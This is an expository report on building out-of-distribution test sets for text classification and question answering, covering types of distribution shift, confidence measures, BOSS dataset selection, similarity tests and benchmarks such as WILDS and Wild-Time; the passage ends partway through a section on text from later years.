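# Distribution shift benchmarks for text classification and question answering: building out-of-distribution test sets and measuring uncertainty on them

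## Background: tasks, kinds of distribution shift and model confidence

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews may have to classify book reviews, and a banking assistant may receive a kind of request that was absent from its training data. To study the problem, researchers compare a model's results on two test sets. The in-distribution (ID) test set comes from the same source as the training data. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test set poses the same task with text from another source, or includes classes absent from training. The comparison shows how much accuracy the model loses and whether its confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer being correct, is still higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

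### The tasks

Text classification assigns a label to a piece of text. In sentiment classification, the label is usually positive or negative. For example, SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, labels "it's a charming and often affecting journey" as positive. Toxicity classification decides whether a comment is abusive. Some classifiers have given a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man", which is not abusive. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes and colleagues, 2022) explains that this happens because the word "gay" often occurs in toxic comments. A feature like this, which predicts the answer in one dataset but not in the task generally, is called a shortcut. Topic classification sorts texts by subject. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) uses the News Category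 Dataset as training data. This dataset holds about 210,000 HuffPost headlines under 42 headings, such as politics and entertainment.

In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). *Parameter Efficient Multi-task Model Fusion with Partial Linearization* (2023) reprints a pair from MNLI, a large NLI dataset. The premise is that cream skimming has two basic dimensions, product and geography, and the hypothesis is "Product and geography are what make cream skimming work." The label is neutral because the premise does not include the claim that these dimensions make cream skimming work.

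This report covers two forms of question answering. In extractive question answering, the model selects a span of a given passage as its answer. If the passage says "The bridge opened in November 2014 after two years of work" and the question is when the bridge opened, the answer is "November 2014". In multiple-choice question answering, the model picks from listed options. For one question in the CommonsenseQA dataset, the model must pick the kind of place where a revolving door also serves as a security measure.

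### From a model's output to a confidence

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict words in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task, often with a small added layer that outputs a score for each class. Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The user states the task in words, sometimes with a few solved examples, and the model continues the text. *GistScore* (2023), a paper on choosing such examples, turns the SST-2 sentence above into a prompt by adding a question about whether the review's sentiment is negative or positive.

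A classifier's raw scores, or logits, can be any numbers. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, …, zₙ for n classes into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)]

If a sentiment classifier gives positive a score of 2 and negative a score of 0, the softmax probability of positive is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. The largest class probability, called the maximum softmax probability, is the simplest measure of the model's confidence. In extractive question answering, the model applies softmax to the scores of candidate answer spans in the passage.

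Models that write their answers need one more step, because a class name may consist of several tokens (the word pieces a language model reads and writes). In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) use only the first token's probability. For example, "positive" splits into "posi" and "tive", so they use the probability of "posi" for the whole word. When two class names begin with the same token, the team renames one before training.

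The formula does not ensure that 88% of answers scored 0.88 are correct. Softmax also divides all of the probability among the classes the model knows, so the most probable label for an input from an unseen class is always wrong. For prompted models, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey from February 2026, notes that token probabilities reflect how plausible a text is given the training data, which need not match the chance that an answer is right. It adds that users who reach a model through a company's interface often cannot see these probabilities. Researchers can instead ask the model to state its confidence in words, or sample several answers and check whether they agree, using 2 to 20 times the usual computation, or more for some methods. The survey finds it unclear whether any of the advanced methods reliably beats a simple score from token probabilities when the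 model has had no training on the task.

### Changes in the input, the label and the link between them

Let x be the input text and y the correct answer. A dataset is a sample from a joint distribution, which factors into the distribution of inputs and the distribution of answers given an input:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution p(x, y) and the test distribution q(x, y). Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, warns that this definition is too broad to be useful alone. It includes swapping the two labels of a binary task, which no one could expect a model to handle. A sensible test set therefore keeps the task recognisably the same. Researchers distinguish shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

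In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays fixed. This is roughly what happens when a classifier trained on reviews of existing products is applied to reviews of a new product. The vocabulary differs, but a given sentence still expresses the same opinion. A model that had learned p(y | x) correctly for every possible text would still predict the right label probabilities after the shift, but real models learn from a limited sample and can make errors on texts unlike those in the sample.

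Label shift changes p(y), the frequency of each answer, and keeps p(x | y) fixed. Suppose that half of the training comments for a toxicity classifier are toxic, but only one in fifty is toxic on the forum that adopts it, and that toxic and non-toxic comments each read the same in both places. If a comment has a 0.9 probability of being toxic under the training distribution, its odds are 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the forum's lower rate multiplies those odds by 1/49, which gives 9 to 49, a probability of about 0.16. A confidence of 0.9 was right for this comment in training but is far too high on the forum. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists p(y | x) among the quantities that change under label shift.

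Concept shift changes p(y | x) directly, so the same text has a different correct answer. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. Michel gives an example from toxicity detection, where some communities have reclaimed words such as "queer" that others use as insults, and even human annotators find such comments hard to judge without knowing the speaker. In both examples, the correct answer depends on a fact outside the text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats shifts in variables that a model cannot capture from the text as a separate problem, which the established corrections for shift do not address. Confidence based on the text alone stays the same when such a variable changes the correct answer, so it cannot be right both before and after the change.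 Hupkes and colleagues note that adding the missing fact to the input, such as the product type, can turn the problem back into covariate shift.

Authors name the kinds of shift differently, so a reader comparing papers has to check each term's formal definition. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in p(y | x). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls the same change "semantic shift" or "concept shift" and includes the arrival of new classes in it.

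### Semantic and background features

The three formulas say little about what in a text has changed. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, proposed a division that many later text benchmarks use. They assume that any representation φ(x) of an input splits into semantic features s, which help to determine the label, and background features b, which do not:

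- φ(x) = [s; b], so the two sets of features are disjoint and together make up the representation.
- p(x) = p(s) · p(b), so they are independent of each other.
- p(b | y) = p(b) for every label y, so the background carries no information about the label.
- p(s | y) ≠ p(s), so the semantic features do carry such information.

Here p is the true distribution, not a model's estimate of it. A background shift mainly changes b. Arora, Huang and He give the example of film reviews from IMDB and book reviews from GoodReads. Words of praise such as "best" and "beautifully" stay much the same, while "movie" is replaced by "book". A semantic shift mainly changes s, most clearly when unseen classes appear. For example, a flight-booking system may receive a request for meal vouchers, or a question-answering system may receive a question that its passage does not answer. They exclude inputs meant for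 a different task altogether, arguing that users generally know what a system is for.

The assumptions have a consequence for confidence. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) · p(b | y) · p(y) ∝ p(s | y) · p(y)

The background term drops out because it is the same for every label. (The derivation also requires s and b to be independent within each class, which the four assumptions do not guarantee.) An ideal classifier's confidence would therefore not change under a background shift, so low confidence would not help detect inputs shifted in this way.

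Arora, Huang and He note that real pairs of datasets often show both types of shift, so they sort each pair by the more prominent one. They class the shift from MNLI to RTE, a smaller NLI dataset, as a background shift because the texts come from a different domain, although RTE also has two labels where MNLI has three. Changing the domain can change the semantic features too. For example, "terrifying" is praise in a review of a horror film but a complaint in a review of an airline.

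Shortcuts also fit the scheme badly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, define biased features as those that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to it in the true distribution. In some NLI datasets, annotators often wrote contradictory hypotheses by adding "no" or "never", and models learned to associate those words with contradiction. Such words are background features by Arora, Huang and He's definition, but models use them as semantic features. A model can then be confidently wrong when an entailed hypothesis contains a negation.

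### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Shifts can also be described by their size. Near-OOD data closely resemble the ID data and far-OOD data plainly do not, but the boundary between them varies from paper to paper. Liu and colleagues use near-OOD for data from the same domain with different classes, and far-OOD for data from another domain. In their near-OOD example from intent classification, which sorts requests to an assistant by what the user wants, a request to make a transfer is ID and a question about what is in a bank account is near-OOD. An example of far-OOD data is the question "Who was the first American in space?" given to a model trained on film reviews.

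Baran and colleagues train on seven HuffPost news topics. Their near-OOD group contains the remaining topics and a set of tweets, their far-OOD group contains reviews, and their "distinct" group contains texts in languages other than English. *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (2023) instead calls a held-out HuffPost topic "same-domain" and uses "near" for news articles from another publisher. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a recent tool for building text classifiers, uses four grades from close to very far, with synthetic gibberish as the farthest. A result on "near-OOD data" therefore means little unless the reader knows which datasets were compared.

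### Where shifted text comes from

Researchers obtain shifted text in several ways, and each imitates a different event in the life of a model.

- Text from another domain, such as restaurant reviews for a model that learned from film reviews, imitates the reuse of a model on new material.
- Text from a later date imitates the ageing of a model while language and facts move on. A model with training data from before 2023 may still place Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain.
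- Text by other authors or groups, for example in African-American English where the training data are in Standard American English, imitates the arrival of new users.
- Held-out classes, which researchers remove from the training data and restore in the test, imitate a new topic or a new kind of request.
- Adversarial writing, in which people or programs compose inputs that make a model fail, imitates a hostile user and also brings shortcuts to light.
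- Rule-based edits can imitate typing errors, as when a program turns "place" into "plcae". Others, such as adding "and true is true" to an NLI hypothesis, imitate nothing that users write and serve to isolate one weakness.

Testing on a different existing collection of text is more realistic than editing test examples, but it gives less control. Two existing collections differ in many ways at once, so a drop in accuracy between them can't be attributed to any one difference. An edit changes one known thing but may produce text that no one would write.

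Recent evidence indicates that dates and user groups matter in practice. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) took real English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the prompts by time, user group and place, and fine-tuned three open models from 2024, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on one part of the data. They then tested each model on another part against a model whose training data included prompts from that part, with GPT-4o as the judge. Across 192 pairings, the model without matching data lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% where the user group differed. These percentages are loss rates in head-to-head comparisons, not drops in accuracy, and they come from small models. Still, they show that ordinary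 changes of user are enough to make training data a poor match.

It is hard to find text that is new to a large model trained on much of the web. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, but still fail when users' goals or the form of interaction change.

### Three questions about uncertainty

Researchers ask whether a model's confidence on a shifted test set is calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are correct. They also ask whether the model abstains on the right inputs when it may decline to answer if its confidence is below some threshold. Calibration does not ensure this. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to withhold.

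The remaining question is whether the model, or a score computed from it, can detect that an input comes from outside the ID data. A flight-booking system should detect the request for meal vouchers, because every label it could assign is wrong. A sentiment classifier that is as accurate on book reviews as on film reviews should be equally confident on both, and its confidence then won't show that the text has changed.

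## Choosing the datasets and checking that they differ

An OOD test set must differ from the ID data but pose the same task, and both conditions need checking. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a procedure for this in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* and used it to build the BOSS benchmark. BOSS has one ID dataset and three OOD datasets for each of five tasks, including sentiment classification, toxicity classification, NLI and extractive question answering. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes BOSS as a frequently used OOD benchmark.

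Yuan and colleagues list three principles for choosing datasets in their code repository, *ood nlp*. The in-distribution dataset should give a model enough knowledge to handle the task, the datasets for a task should come from diverse distributions, and the shifts should be challenging. The team posted a preprint in June 2023 and revised it that October. The abstract of the later NeurIPS paper describes the same protocol, number of datasets and findings as the revised preprint, and the title differs only in using "Benchmarks" instead of "Benchmark".

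### Choosing the ID dataset and gathering candidates

The ID dataset should be large and varied. If it is small or narrow, a model may fail on new text because it never learned the task properly, and the failure will look like an effect of the shift.

For sentiment classification, Yuan and colleagues chose Amazon reviews, which cover 29 kinds of product. They cut the larger subsets to 20,000 reviews each, partly so that no kind of product would dominate, and trained on 10,000 reviews for each of three labels. For NLI they chose MNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs and covers ten genres of written and spoken English. SNLI is larger, with about 549,000 training pairs, but its premises are all image captions.

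The next step is to gather other datasets for the same task. *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2023) surveyed 18 papers on OOD data. Eleven took their test data from a different dataset, three used subsets of a single dataset, and four did both.

Yuan and colleagues considered six sentiment datasets besides Amazon:

- IMDb contains film reviews.
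- SST contains single sentences from film reviews.
- Yelp contains reviews from the website of that name.
- SemEval contains tweets.
- DSC contains more Amazon reviews, so it shares its source with the ID dataset.
- DynaSent contains sentences that its makers selected because a sentiment model got many of them wrong.

### Giving the datasets the same labels

Datasets for the same task often use different labels. Amazon and Yelp reviews have one to five stars, SST sentences have a score between 0 and 1, and IMDb reviews are labeled positive or negative. Yuan and colleagues converted most of the sentiment datasets to three labels. They treated one star as negative, three as neutral and five as positive, and dropped reviews with two or four stars. They split SST's scores into five equal bins and apparently kept only the lowest, middle and highest, as with the stars.

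IMDb has two labels and Amazon has three, so accuracy on the two datasets is not directly comparable. Random guessing gives 50% on IMDb and 33% on Amazon. IMDb also lacks the neutral label, which is the hardest to predict. In *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained a model on several review datasets and tested it on Amazon reviews with all three labels. Its F1 score was 89.4 for positive reviews, 86.6 for negative ones and only 53.7 for neutral ones. F1 combines the share of a label's predictions that are correct with the share of its true cases that the model identifies. A fair comparison of Amazon with IMDb would leave out Amazon's neutral reviews and restrict the model to positive and negative answers on both datasets.

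Labels with the same name can also have different meanings. In the Amazon data, "neutral" means three stars, which people often give when they have both praise and complaints. In DynaSent, it means that a sentence gives no sign of the author's opinion, as in "I scheduled the work for 3 weeks later." Sentences with mixed opinions have a separate label there, and the test set leaves them out. A model that has learned the Amazon meaning will make errors on DynaSent even if it identifies the opinion in every sentence correctly. This is a form of concept shift that is easy to miss because the label names match.

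Simple coding errors can also be mistaken for distribution shift. Pokharel and Agrawal fine-tuned BERT on IMDb, Yelp and SST-2 (a two-label version of SST), each with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The models trained on IMDb and Yelp scored 0.17 and 0.19 on SST-2, and the model trained on SST-2 scored 0.21 on IMDb and 0.16 on Yelp. A model can't be wrong this consistently unless it can tell the two classes apart, so the most likely explanation is that SST-2's labels were reversed relative to the others. If so, the correct scores lie between 0.79 and 0.84. Pokharel and Agrawal treat the low scores as ordinary OOD results, but accuracy well below guessing is a reason to check the labels before drawing any conclusion about shift.

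### Measuring how similar the texts are

To measure similarity, Yuan and colleagues used SimCSE, a model that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be close for texts with similar meanings. If f(x) is the embedding of text x, the average embedding of a dataset A with n texts is

e(A) = [f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)] / n

The similarity of datasets A and B is the cosine of the angle between their averages, multiplied by 100:

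similarity(A, B) = 100 · e(A) · e(B) / (‖e(A)‖ ‖e(B)‖)

A score of 100 means the two averages point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have almost nothing in common. SST and IMDb, which both come from film reviews, score 84.62, while SST and Yelp score 19.43. DynaSent and Yelp score 88.99 because Potts and colleagues took DynaSent's first-round sentences from Yelp reviews and gave writers Yelp sentences to edit in the second round.

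The embedding model can bias the comparison if it was trained on some of the datasets being compared. *SimCSE* (2021) describes one version trained on unlabelled Wikipedia sentences and another trained on MNLI and SNLI. Yuan and colleagues used the Wikipedia version to compare NLI datasets because MNLI and SNLI were among the candidates.

Averaging discards a lot of information. Suppose half of one dataset's texts have the embedding (1, 0) and the other half have (0, 1), while every text in a second dataset has the embedding (1, 1). Both averages point in the same direction, so the similarity is 100, even though the datasets have no embeddings in common.

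A model can do badly on a dataset that is similar to its training data and well on one that isn't. Yuan and colleagues compared several question-answering datasets with SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages. AdvQA, whose questions people wrote to make models fail, has a similarity of 96.29 to SQuAD, but a model trained on SQuAD scores only 51.19 on it in F1, which in extractive question answering measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers. SQuAD Shifts, with passages from sources such as Reddit and the New York Times, has a similarity of only 42.83, but the model scores 89.02. The similarity scores compare embeddings of the passages, but AdvQA is difficult because of its questions.

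The team set no fixed threshold for similarity. They rejected NaturalQuestions, a dataset of real Google queries, partly because its similarity to SQuAD was 73.50, but kept AdvQA at 96.29. They argue that high similarity is expected for AdvQA because its writers started from SQuAD to expose the weaknesses of models trained on it. This is a sensible reason to keep the dataset, but it means the choice depended on judgement as well as the score.

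Pokharel and Agrawal looked for a similarity measure that would predict accuracy. They used 12 datasets from four tasks, and for each comparison they averaged over the 400 pairs formed by 20 training texts and 20 test texts. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another, agreed best with accuracy, in 10 of the 12 cases by one measure of correlation. But each case contains only three test sets, so a correlation could easily arise by chance, and the results include the doubtful SST-2 scores. They did not establish what distance should count as OOD.

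A text's subject may also matter less than what the task requires. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) found that models performed similarly on prompts with similar meanings in only one of the benchmarks it studied, a set of news articles to summarise. On ANLI, an NLI dataset that people wrote to fool models, the kind of reasoning a question required seemed to matter more. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) grouped exam questions by similarity and checked whether the groups matched school subjects such as biology and physics. Grouping by the similarity of a model's predictions recovered the subjects best, embeddings did somewhat worse, and measures based on shared words or word sequences failed. Embedding similarity is therefore a reasonable way to find datasets on the same subject, but a poor way to predict how a model will perform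 on them.

### Measuring the accuracy drop and selecting

Yuan and colleagues then fine-tuned T5, a language model from Google, on the Amazon reviews and tested it on the candidates.

| Test set | Text | Labels | Accuracy (%) | Change from Amazon | Role in BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | product reviews | 3 | 90.94 | | ID |
| IMDb | film reviews | 2 | 92.69 | +1.75 | rejected |
| Yelp | reviews from Yelp | 3 | 89.25 | −1.69 | rejected |
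| SST | sentences from film reviews | 3 | 75.16 | −15.78 | OOD |
| SemEval | tweets | 3 | 49.90 | −41.04 | OOD |
| DynaSent | sentences from or based on Yelp reviews | 3 | 47.38 | −43.56 | OOD |

The protocol avoids using two OOD datasets of the same kind. SST and IMDb are both about films, so it chooses SST under the third principle because SST causes the larger drop in the Amazon-trained model's performance. It chooses DynaSent over Yelp for the same reason. It also chooses SemEval, which is the only set of tweets and causes a large drop too.

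The size of that model is unclear. The paper calls it T5-large when explaining how the datasets were selected, but reports the same scores in a later comparison of training methods that used the smaller T5-base. Anyone repeating the selection should run both.

### Separating shift from difficulty

Yuan and colleagues wanted hard test sets because they thought earlier ones were too easy to be useful for measuring progress. Their survey lists several papers that trained models on one of SST, IMDb, Yelp and Amazon and tested them on another, and their own results show that accuracy barely drops for some of these pairs. If every method scores about 90% on a shifted test set, the set can't show which method handles shift better.

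They cite *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* by Bowman and Dahl (2021), who share part of this concern. Bowman and Dahl argue that unreliable systems score so highly on standard benchmarks that there is little room to show improvement. But they oppose replacing those benchmarks with adversarial OOD sets, because they think doing so guarantees that current models do poorly and obscures the abilities researchers want to measure.

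Selecting datasets by accuracy drop also inflates the average drop. The Amazon-trained model loses about 20 points on average over the five OOD candidates in the table, but about 33 over the three that BOSS includes. BOSS can be used to compare methods on hard cases, but its average drop doesn't estimate how much accuracy a model loses on ordinary new data.

A drop may also reflect a harder task. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate the two effects by training a second model on data from the target domain, the one the first model is moved to. They compare three scores:

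- SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain.
- ST is the score of that model on the target domain.
- TT is the score of a model trained and tested on the target domain.

The usual measure is the source drop, SS − ST. The target drop, TT − ST, is the amount that a model loses by not having trained on the target domain. The two are related by

SS − ST = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT)

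The last term is the difference in difficulty between the domains. In their example, a model scores 90 on its source domain and 75 on each of two target domains, so the source drop is 15 for each. If a model trained on the first target scores 80 there, the target drop is 5 and the other 10 points come from difficulty. If a model trained on the second target scores only 70 there, the target drop is −5. The original model does better on that target than the model trained on it, so the shift does not account for the original model's 15-point drop.

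Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts over seven tasks with 21 models, some fine-tuned and others prompted with a few examples. They found that a large source drop often came from moving to a harder domain, and that test sets of especially hard examples, in which they include BOSS, tend to exaggerate the effect of shift. But their own shifts were fairly small, so mild losses are unsurprising. Their NLI domains were five genres of MNLI, and five of their six sentiment domains were Amazon product categories.

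The target drop includes any difference in how the source and target datasets define their labels. For example, a model trained on Amazon reviews does not learn DynaSent's meaning of "neutral", so it loses accuracy on DynaSent that a model trained on DynaSent would not. Random label errors largely cancel out because they lower TT and ST alike. The measure also requires training data from the target domain, which some test sets lack.

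BOSS includes DynaSent because a model trained on Amazon reviews does badly on it, but that low score is partly a result of how Potts and colleagues chose DynaSent's sentences. They first trained a different model on about 3.8 million examples, 3 million of them Amazon reviews. They used this model to find sentences in Yelp reviews that it probably misread, had people label them, and composed the first-round test set so that the model scored exactly at chance.

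The second round shows that results on such a test depend strongly on the model used to build it. Potts and colleagues trained a new model on data that included the first round. It scored 81.4 on the first-round test set, where the old model scored 33.3. Crowdworkers then wrote sentences to fool the new model, and the team again chose test sentences so that the new model scored at chance, 33.3. The old model scored 56.8 on these sentences, so each model did worse than the other on the test set designed against it. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) raises this concern in its title.

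Even without a deliberate adversary, the ranking of test sets by difficulty can change with the model. In BOSS's results, GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, was given no examples in the prompt and scored 85.63 on Amazon, 74.46 on DynaSent and 68.33 on SemEval. DynaSent was the hardest sentiment set for T5, but GPT-3.5-turbo scored lower on SemEval. Selecting test sets with several different models would reduce the influence of any one model's weaknesses.

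### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

A more direct way to check that two datasets differ is to train a classifier to recognise which dataset a text comes from. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) sets out the steps:

1. Take the same number of texts from each dataset, and label those from the first 0 and those from the second 1.
2. Shuffle the texts and set some aside for testing.
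3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the texts set aside.

If both datasets come from the same distribution, the classifier's accuracy should be close to 50%. With 1,000 test texts, chance alone will usually give a result between 47% and 53%, so a higher figure is evidence of a difference. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review, notes that using more of the texts for training makes a better classifier but leaves fewer for testing, so its accuracy is measured less precisely.

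*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses this test to compare texts that a model may have trained on with texts held out from training. Instead of accuracy, it reports the AUROC, which is the chance that the classifier gives a random text from one dataset a higher score than a random text from the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A weaker classifier might score near 0.5 only because it missed a difference, so the paper uses a small network based on GPT-2 to detect differences in grammar, content and style.

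A high score is also easy to misread, because the classifier may rely on an irrelevant feature, such as usernames in tweets. Yuan and colleagues removed usernames, emoji, hashtags and links from their toxicity datasets, which takes away some of these clues. The classifier may also rely on length. The premises in ContractNLI, an NLI dataset of legal texts, are on average more than 80 times as long as those in MNLI, so a classifier could separate the two datasets by length alone. Repeating the test on texts of similar length shows whether other differences remain.

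The test also doesn't measure how much a difference affects accuracy. *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022) points out that a large change in the features of a text may not reduce accuracy, while an imperceptible one can reduce it greatly if the rule for assigning labels has changed. A classifier given only the texts, without their labels, can't detect a change in that rule.

When both datasets are labelled, researchers can test each part of the joint distribution separately. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) tests for changes in the inputs, the label frequencies, p(x | y) and p(y | x). In one experiment, it changed only the label frequencies in several datasets, including Amazon food reviews. For many of the frequencies tried, the method detected a change in everything except p(x | y), which is the correct result for label shift. Testing p(y | x)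 could show whether two sentiment datasets define "neutral" differently. But the test needs similar texts in both datasets, and datasets chosen to be far apart may have few.

### Human baselines and relabelled samples

If people also do badly on an OOD test set, its questions may be ambiguous or its labels wrong. For DynaSent, five crowdworkers labelled each sentence, and Potts and colleagues compared individual answers with the majority label. The crowdworkers' average F1 score was 88.0 in the first round and 90.0 in the second. The Amazon-trained T5 model does far worse than people on these sentences, with an accuracy of 47.38 on the two rounds together.

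These human scores are partly a result of how the test set was selected. It contains only sentences on which at least four of the five workers agreed, so the workers' average accuracy could not have been below 80%. The workers also had written definitions of the labels, while the T5 model learned only from Amazon's star ratings. Their scores show that people can apply DynaSent's definitions consistently, but not how well people would do if they had learned "neutral" from three-star reviews. Researchers would need the same kind of human baseline on the ID set to measure how much harder the OOD set is for people.

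Relabelling a sample of one dataset under another's instructions tests whether their labels mean the same thing. Potts and colleagues had five workers label each of the roughly 1,100 sentences in SST's development set under DynaSent's instructions. Of the sentences labelled positive in SST, 83% kept their label, as did 84% of the negative ones. Only 44 of the 229 neutral sentences, or 19%, stayed neutral. Of the rest, 64 became positive, 57 negative and 39 mixed, and 25 had no majority label.

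SST's middle category thus contains many sentences that express an opinion, and some of the model errors on SST in BOSS may be disagreements about that category. Relabelling can't show which definition is right, because the new labels depend on the new instructions. It is most informative when the same people label samples from both the ID and the OOD dataset under one set of instructions, without knowing where each text came from. Researchers can then score the model against these labels on both samples and see how much of the performance drop remains.

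## Test sets for text classification

Test sets for text classification differ mainly in where their shifted text comes from. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) splits datasets by topic or genre. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tests on reviews by new users and on comments that mention particular groups of people, while *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tests on text from later years. BOSS and *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) take their out-of-distribution text from separate datasets for the same task. To study uncertainty, *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) builds a set of requests that fit none of a model's labels. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, August 2026) tests a Polish safety classifier on harmful requests unlike most of its training text.

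The scores below come from different models and measures, so they are comparable only within a row. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Test set | ID data | OOD data | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI by genre | telephone conversations | letters; face-to-face conversations | genre | accuracy 81.4 ID; 82.3 and 80.8 OOD |
| Amazon by user | reviews by 5,008 people | reviews by other people | author | accuracy 71.9 on average, 53.8 at the 10th percentile of users |
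| CivilComments by group | comments on online articles | comments that mention one of eight groups | share of each group | worst group well below the average |
| HuffPost by date | headlines up to 2015 | later headlines | date | accuracy 79.4 ID, 70.4 OOD |
| arXiv by date | older paper titles | newer paper titles | date | accuracy 53.8 ID, 45.9 OOD |
| GLUE-X | eight GLUE datasets | 15 test datasets | source of the text | best model's average score 89.2 ID, 74.6 OOD |
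| BOSS, toxicity | Civil Comments | AdvCivil; Implicit Hate; ToxiGen | source and wording | accuracy 87.2 ID; 57.5, 63.8 and 68.8 OOD |
| BOSS, NLI | MNLI | ANLI; ContractNLI; WANLI | source and difficulty | accuracy 89.4 ID; 36.2, 37.1 and 63.3 OOD |
| NaLUE | requests with known intents | requests with unknown intents | unseen classes | detection AUROC 0.987 (standard), 0.877 (near) |
| Gadzi Język | Polish texts, mostly statements | harmful requests in Polish | style and label frequency | macro F1 0.911 ID, 0.699 OOD |

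### Changes of topic and genre

Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether pretraining makes models more robust to distribution shift. They compared thirteen models, from a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, to pretrained transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa. They split Yelp reviews by type of restaurant, Amazon reviews by product category and MNLI by genre. They also trained models on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb, and vice versa.

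The accuracy of the pretrained transformers changed little on the Yelp, Amazon and MNLI splits. They differed most from older models on a task that involves rating how similar two sentences are. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, lost more than 35% of its score when tested on a different set of captions from the one it was trained on, while RoBERTa's score rose slightly.

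Model size did not explain the difference. Larger versions of BERT and of a related model, ALBERT, did not have a smaller gap between SST-2 and IMDb. RoBERTa was more robust than the large version of BERT, and one of the main differences between them is that RoBERTa was pretrained on more data. But the amount of text can't fully explain robustness, because the GloVe word vectors used in some of the older models came from about 840 billion tokens, against roughly 3 billion for BERT. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether low confidence could identify text from unrelated datasets. Models without pretraining often did no better than chance, while the pretrained transformers always did better.

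These results show that a change of topic or genre does not always reduce accuracy much. Similarly, when choosing datasets for WILDS, Koh and colleagues left out Amazon reviews split by category or date, and Yelp reviews split by user or date, because these shifts caused no appreciable drop.

### New users and identity groups

In the Amazon set in WILDS, a model predicts a review's star rating, from one to five. The training reviews come from 5,008 people and the test reviews from others. Koh and colleagues calculate accuracy separately for each test user and report the 10th percentile. A model with standard training had an average accuracy of 71.9%, but for about a tenth of users its accuracy was 53.8% or lower.

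The 18-point gap is between different new users, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses when it moves from familiar users to new ones. Chance also widens the gap, because each user's accuracy is estimated from a limited number of reviews. If a model had a true accuracy of 72% for every user and each user had 50 test reviews, the 10th percentile of measured accuracy would still be about 64%.

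CivilComments contains about 448,000 comments on online articles, each labelled toxic or not. It also records whether a comment mentions any of eight groups: men, women, LGBTQ people, Black people, White people, Christians, Muslims and followers of other religions. The training and test comments come from different articles, but both sets include mentions of all eight groups. Koh and colleagues call this a subpopulation shift, because the test concentrates on parts of the training distribution.

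The test is designed to expose shortcuts that link the mention of a group with toxicity. For each group, Koh and colleagues calculate the model's accuracy separately on toxic and non-toxic comments that mention the group. The score is the lowest of these 16 accuracies. An overall average could hide a serious failure. For example, a classifier that is right on 95% of 950 ordinary comments but only 60% of 50 comments about one group is still 93% accurate overall.

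Koh and colleagues also try to separate the effect of shift from the difficulty of the test data. Like Calderon and colleagues, they argue that the ideal comparison is a model trained on the test domain, but they rarely had enough data to train one. Where feasible, they trained a second model on data from both domains and tested it on the OOD data. If even this model does badly, the shift may be too hard for that kind of model to learn.

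### Text from later years

Yao and colleagues trained models on older text and tested them on newer text. Their HuffPost set asks for the category of a news headline, with 11 categories and a split at 2015. Their arXiv set asks for the subject category of a research paper, given only its title, with 172 categories and papers from 2007 to 2022. If Rₜ is the accuracy in test year t and T is the set of test years, the two measures are

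Average = (1/|T|) · Σ Rₜ, Worst = min Rₜ

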